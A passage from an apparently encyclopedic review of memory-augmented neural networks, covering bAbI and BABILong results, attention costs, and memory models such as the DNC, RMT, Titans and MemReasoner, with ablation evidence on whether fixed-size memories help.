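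The Universal Transformer received each sentence as a vector, which made its task easier than the DNC's. *Metalearned Neural Memory* (2019) therefore separates bAbI results by type of input, and its best model that reads single words had an error of 0.175%. The model in *MEMO* (2020) also solved all 20 tasks, with an error of 0.21%. Franke and colleagues reduced their DNC's mean error to 0.4%, with no failed tasks, by adding training stories for task 16 in which the colours and animals never repeat. After these results, bAbI was no longer useful for comparing good architectures.

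A memory that grows with the input requires a lot of computation when the input is long. Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept only the latest 50 sentences, although bAbI stories can have up to 320, so their network lost anything earlier. A transformer that keeps every word has to compare each new word with all the previous ones. For 100,000 words, that is about 5 billion comparisons per attention head and layer, and for a million words about 500 billion. A DNC head with 512 slots needs only about 51 million comparisons for 100,000 words. However, a transformer can process all positions of a training text in parallel, while a DNC has to process them one at a time.

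### Language models with a learned memory

Long inputs take a lot of computation, which has revived interest in memories of fixed size. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024) introduced BABILong, a test in which a language model must find bAbI-style facts scattered through the text of books and combine them to answer a question. The paper also tested a recurrent memory transformer (RMT), which reads a text in segments and passes a small set of memory vectors from one segment to the next. RMT processed inputs of up to 11 million tokens, while GPT-4 effectively used only a fraction of its 128,000-token window.

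RMT's memory vectors resemble slots, but there are only 16, and the network rewrites them all at every segment. *Titans* (2025) describes a model that stores the past in the weights of a small network instead of in slots, and keeps training that network while it reads. On BABILong, Titans outperformed RMT, GPT-4, and a language model that searched the text for relevant passages and had 70 times as many parameters as Titans.

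These comparisons don't isolate the memory's contribution. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) compares RMT, Titans and a new memory model with GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have long since replaced. The large models failed beyond 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The small memory models held up better after additional training on BABILong itself, but their performance dropped substantially without it.

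A model trained on a test's format can also learn details specific to that test. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) reports that RMT, after training on BABILong, lost much of its accuracy when the stories mentioned new places, even with no book text around the facts. The paper also presents MemReasoner, which is closer to a DNC. It learns to write facts into a memory of fixed size, orders them by when they appeared, and makes several hops over them before it answers. Its training can include labels that mark the relevant facts but doesn't require them. With labels for all the relevant facts, increasing the language model from 1.3 billion to 6 billion parameters made little difference.

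A recurrent model can improve on BABILong without any slots. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) continued training Mamba-2, a recurrent language model, starting each text from the state the model reached at the end of another. After this training on texts of about 2,000 tokens, the model performed reasonably on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. A gain on this test is therefore weak evidence that a particular kind of memory helps, unless the same model fails without it.

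Comparisons of that kind are rare. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans and trained it with and without its memory, though not on BABILong. They cut the input into short chunks, so attention alone couldn't connect distant parts. On the task of predicting the next film a person would watch, the memory raised the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right film always comes first, from 0.34 to 0.44. A standard model that saw the whole history reached 0.45. On predicting hidden words in news articles, the memory raised the F1 score only from 0.040 to 0.043, about the same as the standard model's 0.042. The memory mostly recovered what the chunking had lost. Updating only the memory on new text, with the rest of the network frozen, didn't improve performance.

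Among models with real slots, the Phasor Memory Network of Goo and colleagues shows a similar split. It needed its slots to copy beyond the reach of its attention layers, but they hardly mattered on ordinary text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) suggests that models with compressed memories have lagged behind transformers that keep the full input because they can't go back to an arbitrary part of it. A fixed-size memory has to discard information before the question is available.
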